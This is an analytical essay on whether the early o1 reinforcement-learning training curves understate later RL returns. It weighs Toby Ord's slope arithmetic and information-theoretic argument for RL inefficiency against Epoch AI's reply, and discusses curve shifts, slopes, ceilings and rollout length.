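# Do the early o1 training curves understate what later reinforcement learning can deliver?

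## What the o1 curves showed and how a training curve can improve

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and changing the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers of large language models apply RL after pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text. The base model is the model at the end of pre-training, before RL begins. Since 2024, developers have used RL mainly to make reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

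Reinforcement learning (RL) takes a lot of computing power, or compute, and researchers disagree about how much adding more improves a model's abilities. Much of the disagreement goes back to two charts that OpenAI published in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, concluded from them that ability improves little for the compute added. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, replied that the data are limited and that the rate of improvement has probably risen since. To judge between them, a reader needs to know what the charts plot and what it would mean for a training curve to improve.

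### How the training works

This RL uses verifiable rewards, meaning an automatic check computes the score. The check may compare a final answer with the known one or run a program against a set of tests. Competition mathematics and programming suit this well because right answers are easy to recognise.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup. In its standard mathematics runs, the model receives 48 problems at a time and writes 16 complete attempts, called rollouts, at each, for a total of 768. The check gives every rollout a number, and the algorithm subtracts the average for the 16 rollouts on the same problem. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct rollout ends up with +0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25. The algorithm then makes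 the text of the correct rollouts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the problem contributes nothing to that step. The updated model then tries the next batch, and the cycle repeats for more than 7,000 steps in the largest runs.

During RL, no one tells the model how to reason. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), RL refined o1's chain of thought, making the model better at finding its own errors, splitting hard problems into smaller ones and trying another approach when one failed.

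Besides deciding how much compute to use, the developer of a run like this chooses a recipe: the base model, the algorithm and its settings, the reward, the environments, and the curriculum. Each environment is a task together with the tools the model may use and the check that scores it. The curriculum is the rule for which tasks come when. Two developers can use the same compute with different recipes and get models of quite different ability, so a curve from one training setup may be a poor guide to the next.

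RL scaling means using more compute to train a reasoning model, through more rollouts and more updates. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, this meant going through the same set of problems more times. Inference scaling means using more compute to answer each query, usually by letting the model reason for longer. A developer pays for RL once, whereas longer reasoning adds to the cost of every query.

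### What OpenAI plotted

The charts appear in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1. The vertical axis of each shows pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, on AIME, a fifteen-problem exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. On the 2024 exams, GPT‑4o, an OpenAI model without this training, had a pass@1 of 12%, while the finished o1 reached 74%.

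The left-hand chart plots o1's score during training against training compute, and the right-hand chart plots its score against the compute used for thinking at test time. In both, the points climb steadily, and OpenAI commented that performance improves smoothly with either kind of compute.

The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. A straight line on such a chart means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Progress therefore stays steady only if compute keeps multiplying.

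The training axis most likely counts only RL compute, not pre-training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) argues this about a similar chart that OpenAI showed at the launch of o3, the successor to o1. The earliest version of o1 on that chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME. A model with that little compute would be very unlikely to score so high if the total included pre-training.

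### Ord's reading

The philosopher Toby Ord compared the steepness of the two lines in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). He judged that both horizontal axes cover almost exactly a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, o1's score rose from about 33% to about 66% with more RL compute, and from about 20% to about 80% with more thinking compute. On a fifteen-problem exam, those gains are roughly five and nine more problems solved, respectively.

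The important number is the slope, the gain in score for each tenfold increase in compute. A hundredfold range is two tenfold steps, so the RL line gains about 16.5 points per step and the thinking line about 30. Ord calls the RL slope almost exactly half the thinking slope. At half the slope, RL needs twice as many tenfold steps for the same gain, which squares the required increase in compute. If thinking time needs 100x to go from 20% to 80%, RL needs 10,000x. For smaller gains, a tenfold increase in RL raises the score about as much as a threefold increase in thinking.

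Other results support the thinking half of the comparison. Ord found roughly the same climb, from 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in thinking, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. He also notes that some combinations of model and benchmark level off early or rise more slowly. Far fewer RL training curves are public, because companies tend to keep them confidential. Even so, Ord uses the o1 training curve, together with a longer one from the o3 launch, as a main support for his wider argument that cheap gains from RL scaling are nearly over.

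OpenAI's original axes have no compute figures, but *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the later paper version of Ord's essay, reproduces a copy with relative numbers that confirm the hundredfold range. The curves also have only a handful of points, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cautions that such trends often depend on details outsiders cannot see.

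### Why the line must bend

No score can pass 100%, so a line that gains 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute must eventually flatten. Ord interprets the o1 points as the middle of a larger S-curve, where scores rise slowly at first, climb for a long stretch in a nearly straight line, then rise slowly again near the top.

Later research bears him out on the shape. Khatri and colleagues fitted curves of this kind to their own RL runs, with the formula

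$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

Here C is the RL compute, R_C is the score at that compute and R_0 is the score at the start. A is the ceiling, the score the curve approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how sharply the curve rises around that point. In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000. These scores were on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, and they are easier to predict than scores on an outside exam such as AIME.

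Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derived the S-curve from a simplified mathematical model. In the model, RL shifts a language model's preferences among strategies it already has, and the score follows an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. A straight line is a further approximation, and both hold only over a limited range. When the researchers fitted such curves early in real training runs, the curves forecast the rest of the run reliably for some mixtures of training data and some test subjects, but not for others. The o1 line is therefore a reasonable summary of one run over the range it covers, but extending it by several tenfold increases in compute is risky.

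### Shift, slope and ceiling

Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) explains what to look for when a developer finds a better recipe and draws its curve on the same chart. The paper is about thinking time, but the geometry is the same for training.

The whole curve may shift to the left, so that the new recipe reaches every score with a fixed fraction of the former compute and the slope stays the same. Ord does not rate such a shift very highly, because when the compute required grows exponentially, dividing it by a constant is useful but the growth is still exponential.

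The curve may also become steeper, so that each tenfold increase in compute improves performance more than before. Ord gives an example from game-playing programs. The standard method, minimax, looks ahead through every sequence of moves, so the compute it needs grows exponentially with the depth of the search. Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot affect the result. In the best case it halves the exponent, which doubles the slope on a chart of this kind.

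A new recipe may also level off at a higher score. If the old recipe levels off at 40% and the new one at 80%, the new one can reach scores that the old one could not reach with any amount of compute.

On the o1 RL line, shifting the curve and changing its slope have very different effects. A recipe three times as efficient as o1's would gain about 8 points at every level of compute, because a factor of three is 0.48 of a tenfold step on a log scale and each tenfold step adds 16.5 points. This gain wouldn't grow with compute, since the next tenfold increase would still add 16.5 points. A recipe with twice the slope would add 33 points per tenfold increase. The table follows both recipes from the left edge of OpenAI's chart, treating the curves as straight lines.

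| Recipe | Score at the start | After 10x the compute | After 100x the compute | Compute needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The o1 line | 33% | 49.5% | 66% | about 4,300x |
| Three times as efficient | 41% | 57% | 74% | about 4,300x |
| Twice the slope | 33% | 66% | 99% | about 66x |

(The 99% is where the straight line stops being believable. A real curve would have flattened well before.)

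The last column comes from dividing the 60 points by the slope, which gives the number of tenfold increases in compute needed. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, the climb takes 3.64 of them, or about 4,300x. At 33 points it takes 1.82, or about 66x, which is the square root of 4,300. The more efficient recipe still needs 4,300x, but it starts from a third as much compute.

Ord's figure for the climb from 20% to 80% is 10,000x because he takes the RL slope as exactly half of 30, which is 15 points per tenfold increase instead of 16.5. At that slope, 60 points take four tenfold increases. The difference of 1.5 points is hardly visible on a chart without numbers, but it more than doubles the answer. A straight line probably gives too low a figure, though. An S-curve that runs from 0% to 100% through the same two readings, 33% and 66%, flattens towards both ends and needs about 11,000x for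 the same climb. Ord's round number is therefore fair for the o1 recipe, but it may not hold for others.

### Telling the changes apart

Results at a single budget cannot distinguish a shift in the curve from a steeper slope. In the table, the recipe with twice the slope is 16.5 points ahead of the o1 line after a tenfold increase in budget. A recipe with the old slope and ten times the efficiency would be ahead by the same amount. After another tenfold increase, the steeper recipe's lead doubles to 33 points, while the more efficient one's stays at 16.5. Telling them apart requires running both recipes at several budgets on the same test.

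Small runs can also make the worse recipe look better. If B rises in the formula and nothing else changes, the new curve lies below the old one before the midpoint and above it afterward. A developer who compared the two recipes only in runs that stopped before the midpoint would therefore keep the one that is worse beyond it. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better with little compute turned out worse when they extended the curves to large amounts.

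A higher ceiling also makes the middle of the curve steeper. At the midpoint, the formula gives a slope of about 0.58 × B × (A − R_0) per tenfold increase in compute. If the score starts at zero and the ceiling rises from 80% to 100%, with B and C_mid unchanged, every score on the curve rises by a quarter, and so does the slope. Someone who saw only the middle stretch, which is all that OpenAI published for o1, would see a steeper slope but could not tell that the ceiling had moved.

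Claims about progress in RL do not always separate these changes. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI writes both that better algorithms can shift an RL curve substantially and that progress since o1 and o3 has likely improved the slope. If only the shift is real, Ord's arithmetic still holds, though each score would take less compute. A change in slope would make his arithmetic wrong, at least as a forecast, and a higher ceiling would allow scores that the o1 recipe might never have reached.

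## The case that the early curves understate later returns

Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads the Insights team at Epoch AI, replied to Ord on 16 February 2026 in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter whose posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the organisation's. He answers two of Ord's claims. The first is that RL helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, so its gains add to the cost of every query. The second is that RL needs 10,000x more compute to match what 100x more thinking provides. Denain thinks both claims may be overstated, but he agrees with much of Ord's analysis.

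### What Denain accepts

Denain agrees that when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, letting it do so is often more efficient than doing more RL. He even suspects that Ord understates the gains from inference scaling. Ord's estimates mostly cover longer reasoning and leave out other ways of using compute on a query, such as sampling many answers and picking the best.

Denain also accepts much of Ord's account of what RL does. More RL lets a model complete tasks that it could not complete before, however long it thought, including many of the software tasks that the research organisation METR uses to test AI systems. But harder tasks often take more steps, and RL does not seem to fit more steps into a single forward pass, the run through the network that produces the next piece of text. The model therefore has to write more, and the user would have to pay for that extra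 text each time even if the RL curve were steeper.

On cost, Denain replies that the price of any given level of ability falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens (pieces of text) to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT‑5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly 3x over eight months, or about 5x a year, the low end of Denain's rough estimate of 5–10x. He attributes the decline to smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, more concise reasoning, better software and cheaper chips, but he warns that benchmarks may overstate the smaller models' ability.

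This is a good reply to the claim that the costs will persist, but it isn't evidence about the slope of the RL curve. If a score costs a fifth of what it did a year ago, the inference curve has shifted, and better pre-training or cheaper hardware could cause that shift with no change in RL.

### How far the thin data go

Denain finds it hard to draw strong conclusions from the o1 chart, where the scores have to be read by eye. If Ord misread the o1 training line by three points at each end, the true rise over a hundredfold increase in compute could be 27 or 39 points instead of the 33 he read. Going from 20% to 80% would take about 28,000x more compute at the lower slope and about 1,200x at the higher one, so the 10,000x figure is at best a rough order of magnitude.

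Sparse data make Ord's number less reliable, but the error could go in either direction, so they give no reason to expect a higher slope. Ord also checked his estimate against the longer training curve from the o3 launch and against comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT‑5, and Denain grants that these are broadly consistent with it. The Unjournal, a group that organises public evaluations of research, noted in its April planning page *Team Discussion* (2026) that nobody had yet done an independent quantitative audit of Ord's inferences.

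Denain's case that returns are higher now depends on evidence that the recipes have improved. Some of that evidence comes from the study by Khatri and colleagues, where he sees one recipe with more than twice the slope of another, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3. Otherwise, he mostly argues from what OpenAI had reason to work on.

### How small RL's share of training was

Denain thinks it makes sense that OpenAI did not focus on getting the most from its RL compute at the time of o1 and o3. RL was a small part of the total training cost, so the returns were good enough without much optimisation. He gives no figures for this, and OpenAI has not published the amounts.

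As an illustration, Ord supposes that if pre-training used 1 unit of compute, adding RL brought the total to 1.01 for o1 and to 1.1 for o3, which had ten times as much RL. These figures are not measurements, but disclosures from other developers suggest that they are reasonable. Khatri and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for its model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. For the related model DeepSeek-R1, Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of reasoning models puts the share much higher, at about 20%, though this estimate has many uncertainties.

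The same analysis puts RL at under 1% of pre-training for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Those two are poor guides to o1 because both companies first trained their models on worked solutions, many written by other reasoning models. More usefully, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that every company was spending little on RL, and that raising that spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

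In July 2025, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart of its training compute, which Ord takes to suggest that RL compute had reached the level of pre-training. He did not think OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had quite reached that level by November 2025. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, a February 2026 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, he guessed that RL compute could still grow by about 10x before it matched pre-training.

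The table shows how these shares affect a developer's incentives. A developer who wants the benefit of a recipe three times as efficient can look for one, or can keep the old recipe and triple the RL compute. The third column shows how much tripling RL compute would increase total training compute. The last column shows what share of the total the better recipe would save if the developer only wanted to match the old score.

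| RL compute relative to pre-training | Source of the figure | Increase in the total from tripling RL | Saving from a recipe three times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Ord's illustration for o1 | 2% | 0.7% |
| 3.75% | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 7% | 2.4% |
| 10% | Ord's illustration for o3 | 18% | 6% |
| 100% | Grok 4, on Ord's reading | 100% | 33% |

If RL made up about 1% of o1's training compute, as supposed, OpenAI could have tripled it with only 2% more training compute overall. On the o1 curve, tripling RL compute adds about 8 points, the same gain as finding a recipe three times as efficient. At Grok 4's share of about 50%, tripling RL compute doubles total training compute, so research into a more efficient recipe looks much more worthwhile.

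Ord and Denain both rely on RL's small share of training compute. Ord uses it to explain why RL was worthwhile for companies despite its poor slope, because the early gains took little additional compute. Denain uses it to explain why nobody had to fix the slope, and both explanations can be true of the same run.

### Why a small share does not prove neglect

The cost of the final run may be a poor measure of the incentive to find a more efficient recipe. Developers also run many experiments to find out which problems, rewards and settings work, and Epoch AI's 2025 analysis raised the possibility that these cost far more than the main training run. In March 2026, Denain himself published an article with Cheryl Wu titled *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. If OpenAI made dozens of trial runs on the way to o1, a more efficient recipe would have saved compute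 on all of them, so the incentive to find one was stronger than the table implies.

OpenAI also had time to work on the recipe. It had reportedly been developing reasoning models since 2023, and Epoch AI's analysis mentions this as a reason why its training might be more efficient than DeepSeek's. (It also gives a reason for the opposite view, which fits Denain's argument better: DeepSeek had less compute and so more pressure to economise.)

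If tripling the RL compute cost 2% and brought 8 points, money is very unlikely to have kept o1's training short. OpenAI may instead have run short of suitable problems, found that training became unstable, or had a release date to meet. Any of these limits would have given it good reason to improve its recipe, even with compute to spare. The low cost of RL therefore makes it plausible that OpenAI neglected compute efficiency, but it is weaker evidence that the whole recipe was crude.

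The argument suggests roughly when returns should have improved. The pressure to economise was slight for o1, moderate for o3 and strong only once RL cost nearly as much as pre-training. xAI reached that point in mid-2025, and the other large developers probably reached it later. Ord's finding that o3's curve continued at about the same slope as o1's is therefore only a weak objection to Denain, who counts both models as early. The better test is whether models from late 2025 onwards gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

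### Where the later effort went

Denain attributes much of the likely progress since o1 to better and more varied tasks and environments. He adds that developers have put more effort into extending RL to new domains than into pushing it as far as possible in mathematics and programming.

Spreading RL compute across more domains could make RL look less effective on a single exam than it is. If a developer increased RL compute tenfold and divided it equally among mathematics and nine new domains, mathematics would get the same amount as before. A chart of AIME scores against total RL compute would be flat, apart from any benefit to mathematics from training in the other domains, even though the model had improved in those nine domains. Ord's estimate comes mainly from AIME, so it can't reflect those improvements.

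But gains from adding new domains don't show that returns within each domain are any steeper. Early gains in a new domain presumably take little compute, as they did in mathematics, and each further step then takes a multiple of the compute. The supply of domains may also be limited. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI called it highly uncertain how well this training generalises to subjects where answers are harder to check, and said developers may struggle to find enough varied problems. Ord wrote in the forum thread that RL improves the abilities that a developer can check automatically and cares enough to train, so benchmarks now give a less representative picture of what models can do.

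Denain's explanation for why a steeper slope might not show up is reasonable, but it also leaves him with less evidence that the slope exists. If developers have not pushed RL much further in mathematics and programming, there will be few later curves in those subjects to compare with o1's.

### What happened in pre-training

Researchers have studied scaling for longer in pre-training than in RL. When they plot a pre-trained model's prediction error against compute, with both axes logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line. A better method can shift this line or change its steepness. The steepness is called the exponent, and it corresponds to the slope of an RL training curve.

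Hestness and colleagues, in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), found that better models mostly shifted the error curve down and left its exponent about the same. Ho and colleagues found much the same in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), where they fitted several statistical models to the record of language models. In one that allowed for both shifts and changes in the exponents, the gains came overwhelmingly from methods that act like a multiplier on the size of the model and its data. Another, which allowed only the exponents to improve, predicted held-out results about as poorly as statistical models that assumed no algorithmic progress, and its estimated rates of change were generally tiny, around 0.001 to 0.01. Ho and colleagues concluded that changes in the exponents were theoretically plausible but had contributed very little.

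If RL follows this pattern, later recipes will have shifted the o1 line without changing its slope, and raising accuracy from 20% to 80% will still take roughly 10,000 times as much training compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that two of the largest advances in pre-training saved substantially more at high compute than at low compute. One was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was the move from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Developers at the frontier gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while those who built small models gained far less, about as much as they did from better hardware. When the saving grows with compute, the newer method's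 curve is steeper and the gap between the two curves widens.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Newer language models have also tended to be larger, so in a historical record it is easy to mistake an advantage that comes with size for one that comes with time. Gundlach and colleagues similarly write that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline.

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the difference into two short formulas. Let C be a model's capabilities, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. The usual assumption is

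$$C = A \cdot T$$

Raising A from 10 to 100 then multiplies capabilities by ten at every level of compute, which is a pure shift. The appendix contrasts this with an extreme case of algorithms that only pay off at scale:

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

With T at 10, raising A from 10 to 100 now leaves C at 100. With T at 100, the same improvement raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. As long as A is at least as large as T, C = T², so ten times the compute brings a hundred times the capabilities. On a chart with logarithmic axes, that doubles the slope. Once compute (T) exceeds the quality of the algorithms (A), the slope falls back to its old value.

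In RL, something like the second formula would support Denain's argument. The o1 run was small by later standards, and a method that helps only in large runs would have been no use to OpenAI in 2024, even if somebody there had thought of it. The appendix also suggests that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were increasing their compute. This extends the incentive argument, since a company that plans much larger RL runs will look for methods that work well in them, and some of those methods may change the slope.

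Gundlach and colleagues warn that if progress depends on scale, limits on compute make new improvements harder to discover as well as harder to use. In 2025, Epoch AI expected growth in RL compute to slow from 10x every few months to about 4x a year once it caught up with compute for the rest of training. The search for steeper curves would then slow just when companies had the most to gain from it.

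It is uncertain how much of this carries over to RL. Pre-training exponents describe prediction error, whereas the o1 line describes exam scores, which cannot exceed 100%. An RL recipe also includes the choice of tasks. The pre-training record shows that a change of slope is possible, but it is not enough reason to expect one by default.

### From a shift to a slope

Within a few sentences, Denain cites the recipe with more than twice the slope as an example of a shift, makes the incentive argument, and concludes that the slope has probably improved.

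The incentive argument does not support his conclusion about slope. A developer who wants to save compute benefits from a shift in the curve immediately and in every run, whereas a steeper curve helps only in runs that are large enough and may even be worse in small ones. If OpenAI had been ignoring efficiency and then began to care about it, the most natural result would be a shift. Support for the claim about slope has to come from the comparisons between algorithms and the effect of better tasks.

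The slope has a large effect on total training compute once RL uses as much compute as pre-training. Suppose a model gains 16.5 points on an exam harder than AIME for each tenfold increase in RL compute, as o1 did on AIME, and its developer wants another 33 points. With the old slope, this takes 100x the RL compute, which multiplies total training compute by about 50. If the slope has doubled, it takes 10x the RL compute, and the total grows by Ord's figure of 5.5x. A recipe that is ten times as efficient but has the old slope also raises the total by 5.5x. For the next 33 points, however, that recipe would need another hundredfold increase in RL compute, compared with a tenfold increase at the doubled slope.

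Repeated shifts can still add up, even if the slope stays the same. If recipes became three times as efficient every year, scores on the o1 line would rise by about 8 points a year with no additional compute. Denain could then be wrong about the slope but still right that Ord overstates the obstacle to progress, as long as researchers kept finding improvements at that rate. Ord leaves some room for this. In the forum thread, he gave research and engineering improvements, new compute and the remaining room to scale RL as reasons he expected appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards rather than in 2026.

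## The case that reinforcement learning is inherently inefficient

Denain's argument implies that o1's recipe was immature and that developers have since found better ones. Ord has reason to doubt that better recipes can help much, because he thinks RL gives a model very little to learn from for the compute it uses, even when a developer runs it well. He makes this case in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), which he wrote a month before his essay on the o1 chart and which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also published. If he is right, the slope of the o1 line is shallow largely because of RL itself, and later developers will face the same problem.

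### How much a model can learn from each token

Ord counts in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

During pre-training, the model predicts the next token and is then shown the actual one. GPT‑4 chooses from about 100,000 tokens, and singling out one of them takes about 16 bits, so that is the most a model could learn from one prediction, and only at the very start. The figure drops to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 bits once it can also use the preceding text. Ord thinks it stays there for most of pre-training.

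As a rough check, he assumes GPT‑4 has about 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Those can hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and the model trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or about 3 bits of storage per token. The match is reassuring but doesn't prove much, because it compares storage capacity with the amount of training data and doesn't measure what the model learned.

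In RL with a pass-or-fail check, the model writes an entire rollout before it receives one bit of feedback. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and about 23,000 in the May 2025 version, so Ord considers 10,000 tokens a reasonable minimum for training on long chains of thought at the time of o1. At that length, RL provides 0.0001 bits per token, about 1/30,000 of the 3 bits per token in pre-training. Ord's essay on the o1 chart gives the rounder estimate that RL receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pre-training per unit of compute.

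The gap is wider for agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools. METR let o3 use about 16 million input and output tokens on each task in one of its test suites. At that budget, o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half. Ord guesses that about a million of those tokens were output. Training on such tasks with a pass-or-fail check would provide at most one bit of information per million output tokens, so Ord puts RL's information per token at around a millionth of pre-training's.

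Learning only whether an answer is right or wrong also gives a model less information than seeing the correct answer. Suppose a model considers four tokens equally likely. If it sees the correct one, it gains 2 bits. If it picks one and learns only whether the pick was right, it gains 0.81 bits on average, because a wrong pick leaves three candidates. In a rollout, the model gets a single right-or-wrong signal for thousands of picks. A correct rollout may include bad steps that the model later repaired, and the algorithm makes those steps more probable along with the good ones.

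In the largest runs by Khatri and colleagues, 7,000 steps of 768 rollouts each could deliver at most about 5.4 million bits of information, or one bit per rollout. That is less than a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, pre-training would supply as much from 1.8 million tokens of text, roughly the length of a dozen novels.

### Why one bit is the most a rollout can give

A pass-or-fail result carries a full bit only when the model passes half the time. For a success rate p, the average information per rollout is the binary entropy:

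$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At p = 0.5, this gives exactly 1 bit. At p = 0.01, a success carries about 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in 100 rollouts on average. Each failure carries about 0.0145 bits, because it was almost certain. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits per rollout.

The table applies the formula to rollouts of 10,000 tokens. The last column shows how often all 16 rollouts on a problem get the same result, in which case the algorithm has nothing to compare.

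| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Tokens written per bit | Groups of 16 that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 10,000 | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21,000 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 124,000 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 877,000 | 98% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 124,000 | 85% |

As the bottom row shows, a rollout from a model that succeeds 99% of the time provides as little information as one from a model that fails 99% of the time. Ord points out that this matters because many practical uses need reliability above 99%. He adds that a developer who tries to save tokens by training on short, easy tasks also gets little information from each rollout.

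### What the bits leave out

Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. A model may fail to absorb much of what pre-training offers, so a higher limit does not guarantee more learning. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of what pre-training supplies, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, is of little use to anybody.

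Ord still thinks a millionfold gap is too large to dismiss. If pre-training taught no more per token than the upper limit for RL on long agent tasks, a model would retain less than one bit from every million predictions. By his figures, GPT‑4 would then hold less than one bit of real information per 100,000 parameters. That seems very unlikely, so Ord is probably right that a model learns more from a token of pre-training than from a token of RL on long agent tasks, at least when learning means storing information.

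But RL has clearly worked, and a few million bits seem far too few to explain its success. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) addresses this puzzle. Its author at first agreed with reasoning like Ord's and was long puzzled by RL's continuing successes.

RL may work with so little information partly because the base model already contains most of what it needs. If RL mainly changes how often a model uses each strategy it already has, as in the simplified model by Cheng and colleagues, then picking one strategy out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits, while learning that strategy from nothing could take millions.

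Ord's best guess is that RL can teach a narrow skill to great depth, but that what the model learns lacks generality because RL gives it little information. DeepMind trained an agent that played Go far better than any human but couldn't have played tic-tac-toe. Pre-training covered thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, so a better score on one benchmark usually meant that the model had improved elsewhere too. Ord expects less of this broad improvement as RL takes up more of training.

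This guess is hard to reconcile with Ord's reading of the o1 chart. A month after making it, he wrote that the poor scaling on that chart fits with RL's extreme information inefficiency. But AIME tests mathematics, one of the subjects where developers have concentrated their RL. If low information harms breadth but not depth in the trained subjects, it should not have made the AIME line shallow.

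### Why a constant handicap cannot flatten the line

A commenter on the essay, whom Ord addresses as Jacob, raised a more basic objection. If RL always needs 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training to learn the same amount, its curve shifts right but its slope stays the same.

The algebra is short. Suppose the score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in compute C:

$$S = a + b\log_{10} C$$

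Now suppose that a less efficient method needs k times as much compute to reach each score:

$$S = a + b\log_{10}(C/k) = (a - b\log_{10} k) + b\log_{10} C$$

With k = 10,000, every score is 4b points lower, but the next tenfold increase still adds b points. The slope falls only if k grows with the size of the run. If k is proportional to C^q, the slope becomes b(1 − q).

Ord needed k to grow quickly because his essay also compares RL with pre-training. Each step from GPT‑1 to GPT‑4 used about 100x more pre-training compute. Ord cites estimates by Andy Jones and by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about 1,000x more inference. He reads the o1 chart as showing that RL needs twice as many tenfold steps as inference, so he concludes that the same improvement takes about 1,000,000x more RL. RL would then need six tenfold steps where pre-training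 needs two, which makes its slope a third of the pre-training slope. For falling information to explain this, q must be two-thirds, which means that each hundredfold increase in RL compute cuts what the model learns per unit of compute by a factor of about 22.

Ord accepted most of the objection. He replied that he had meant to draw a loose connection between two large effects, and agreed that the theory doesn't have quite the right shape to explain the data. But the commenter had also suggested three reasons why RL's efficiency might get worse during training.

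Rising accuracy can make reinforcement learning less efficient, since a model that nearly always succeeds learns little from each result. This hardly matters over the range of the o1 chart, though. Binary entropy is 0.91 bits at a success rate of 33% and 0.92 bits at 66%, so if the training problems were about as hard as AIME, each rollout gave about as much information at the end as at the start. Accuracy becomes a serious problem only later, if the developer doesn't move on to harder problems. At 95%, a rollout gives 0.29 bits. Pre-training also yields less information as the model improves, falling from 16 bits to 3.

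Another reason is overfitting. If a developer trains repeatedly on a few problems, the model increasingly learns things that help only on those problems. The commenter thought this counted against RL in 2025 but expected it to fade. At the time, adding RL compute was cheaper than adding good problems, and the commenter expected developers to spend more on problems too once compute became expensive.

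The remaining explanation is the length of rollouts, which Ord and the commenter both considered a real cause. The commenter guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pre-training, while Ord had estimated three times as many.

### How longer rollouts can halve the slope

Ord took his evidence from DeepSeek's paper on R1. Over about 8,000 training steps, the average rollout grew from 500 tokens to about 9,000, although DeepSeek had not set out to make rollouts longer. Each rollout still provided at most one bit of information, so the information per token kept falling.

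Suppose that the length of a rollout is proportional to the number of steps so far. At step n, each rollout has cn tokens, where c is a constant. If every step uses the same number of rollouts and compute is proportional to tokens, the compute for N steps is proportional to

$$c(1 + 2 + \dots + N) \approx \frac{cN^2}{2}$$

Total compute therefore grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100x the compute allows only 10x the steps. Suppose also that the score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in steps. The score then rises by b points for each hundredfold increase in compute, or only b/2 points for each tenfold increase.

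DeepSeek's rollouts did not start from zero length, so the full effect takes time to appear. The table follows one place in the training batch, where rollout length grows linearly from 500 to 9,000 tokens. The last column compares the slope over the latest tenfold increase in steps with the slope for rollouts of constant length.

| Training steps | Length of a rollout | Tokens written so far | Compute for the last 10x in steps | Slope compared with constant length |
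|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 585 | 43,400 | – | – |
| 800 | 1,350 | 740,000 | 17x | 81% |
| 8,000 | 9,000 | 38 million | 51x | 58% |

If lengths had kept growing at that rate, the next tenfold increase in steps would have taken about 90x the compute, and the slope would have been 51% of the constant-length slope.

The commenter agreed with Ord's calculation and generalised it. If rollout length at step n grows as n^k, total compute over N steps grows as N^(k+1), which divides the slope by k + 1. Linear growth (k = 1) gives a factor of two. Ord's factor of three would require rollout length to grow with the square of the number of steps, much faster than DeepSeek's did.

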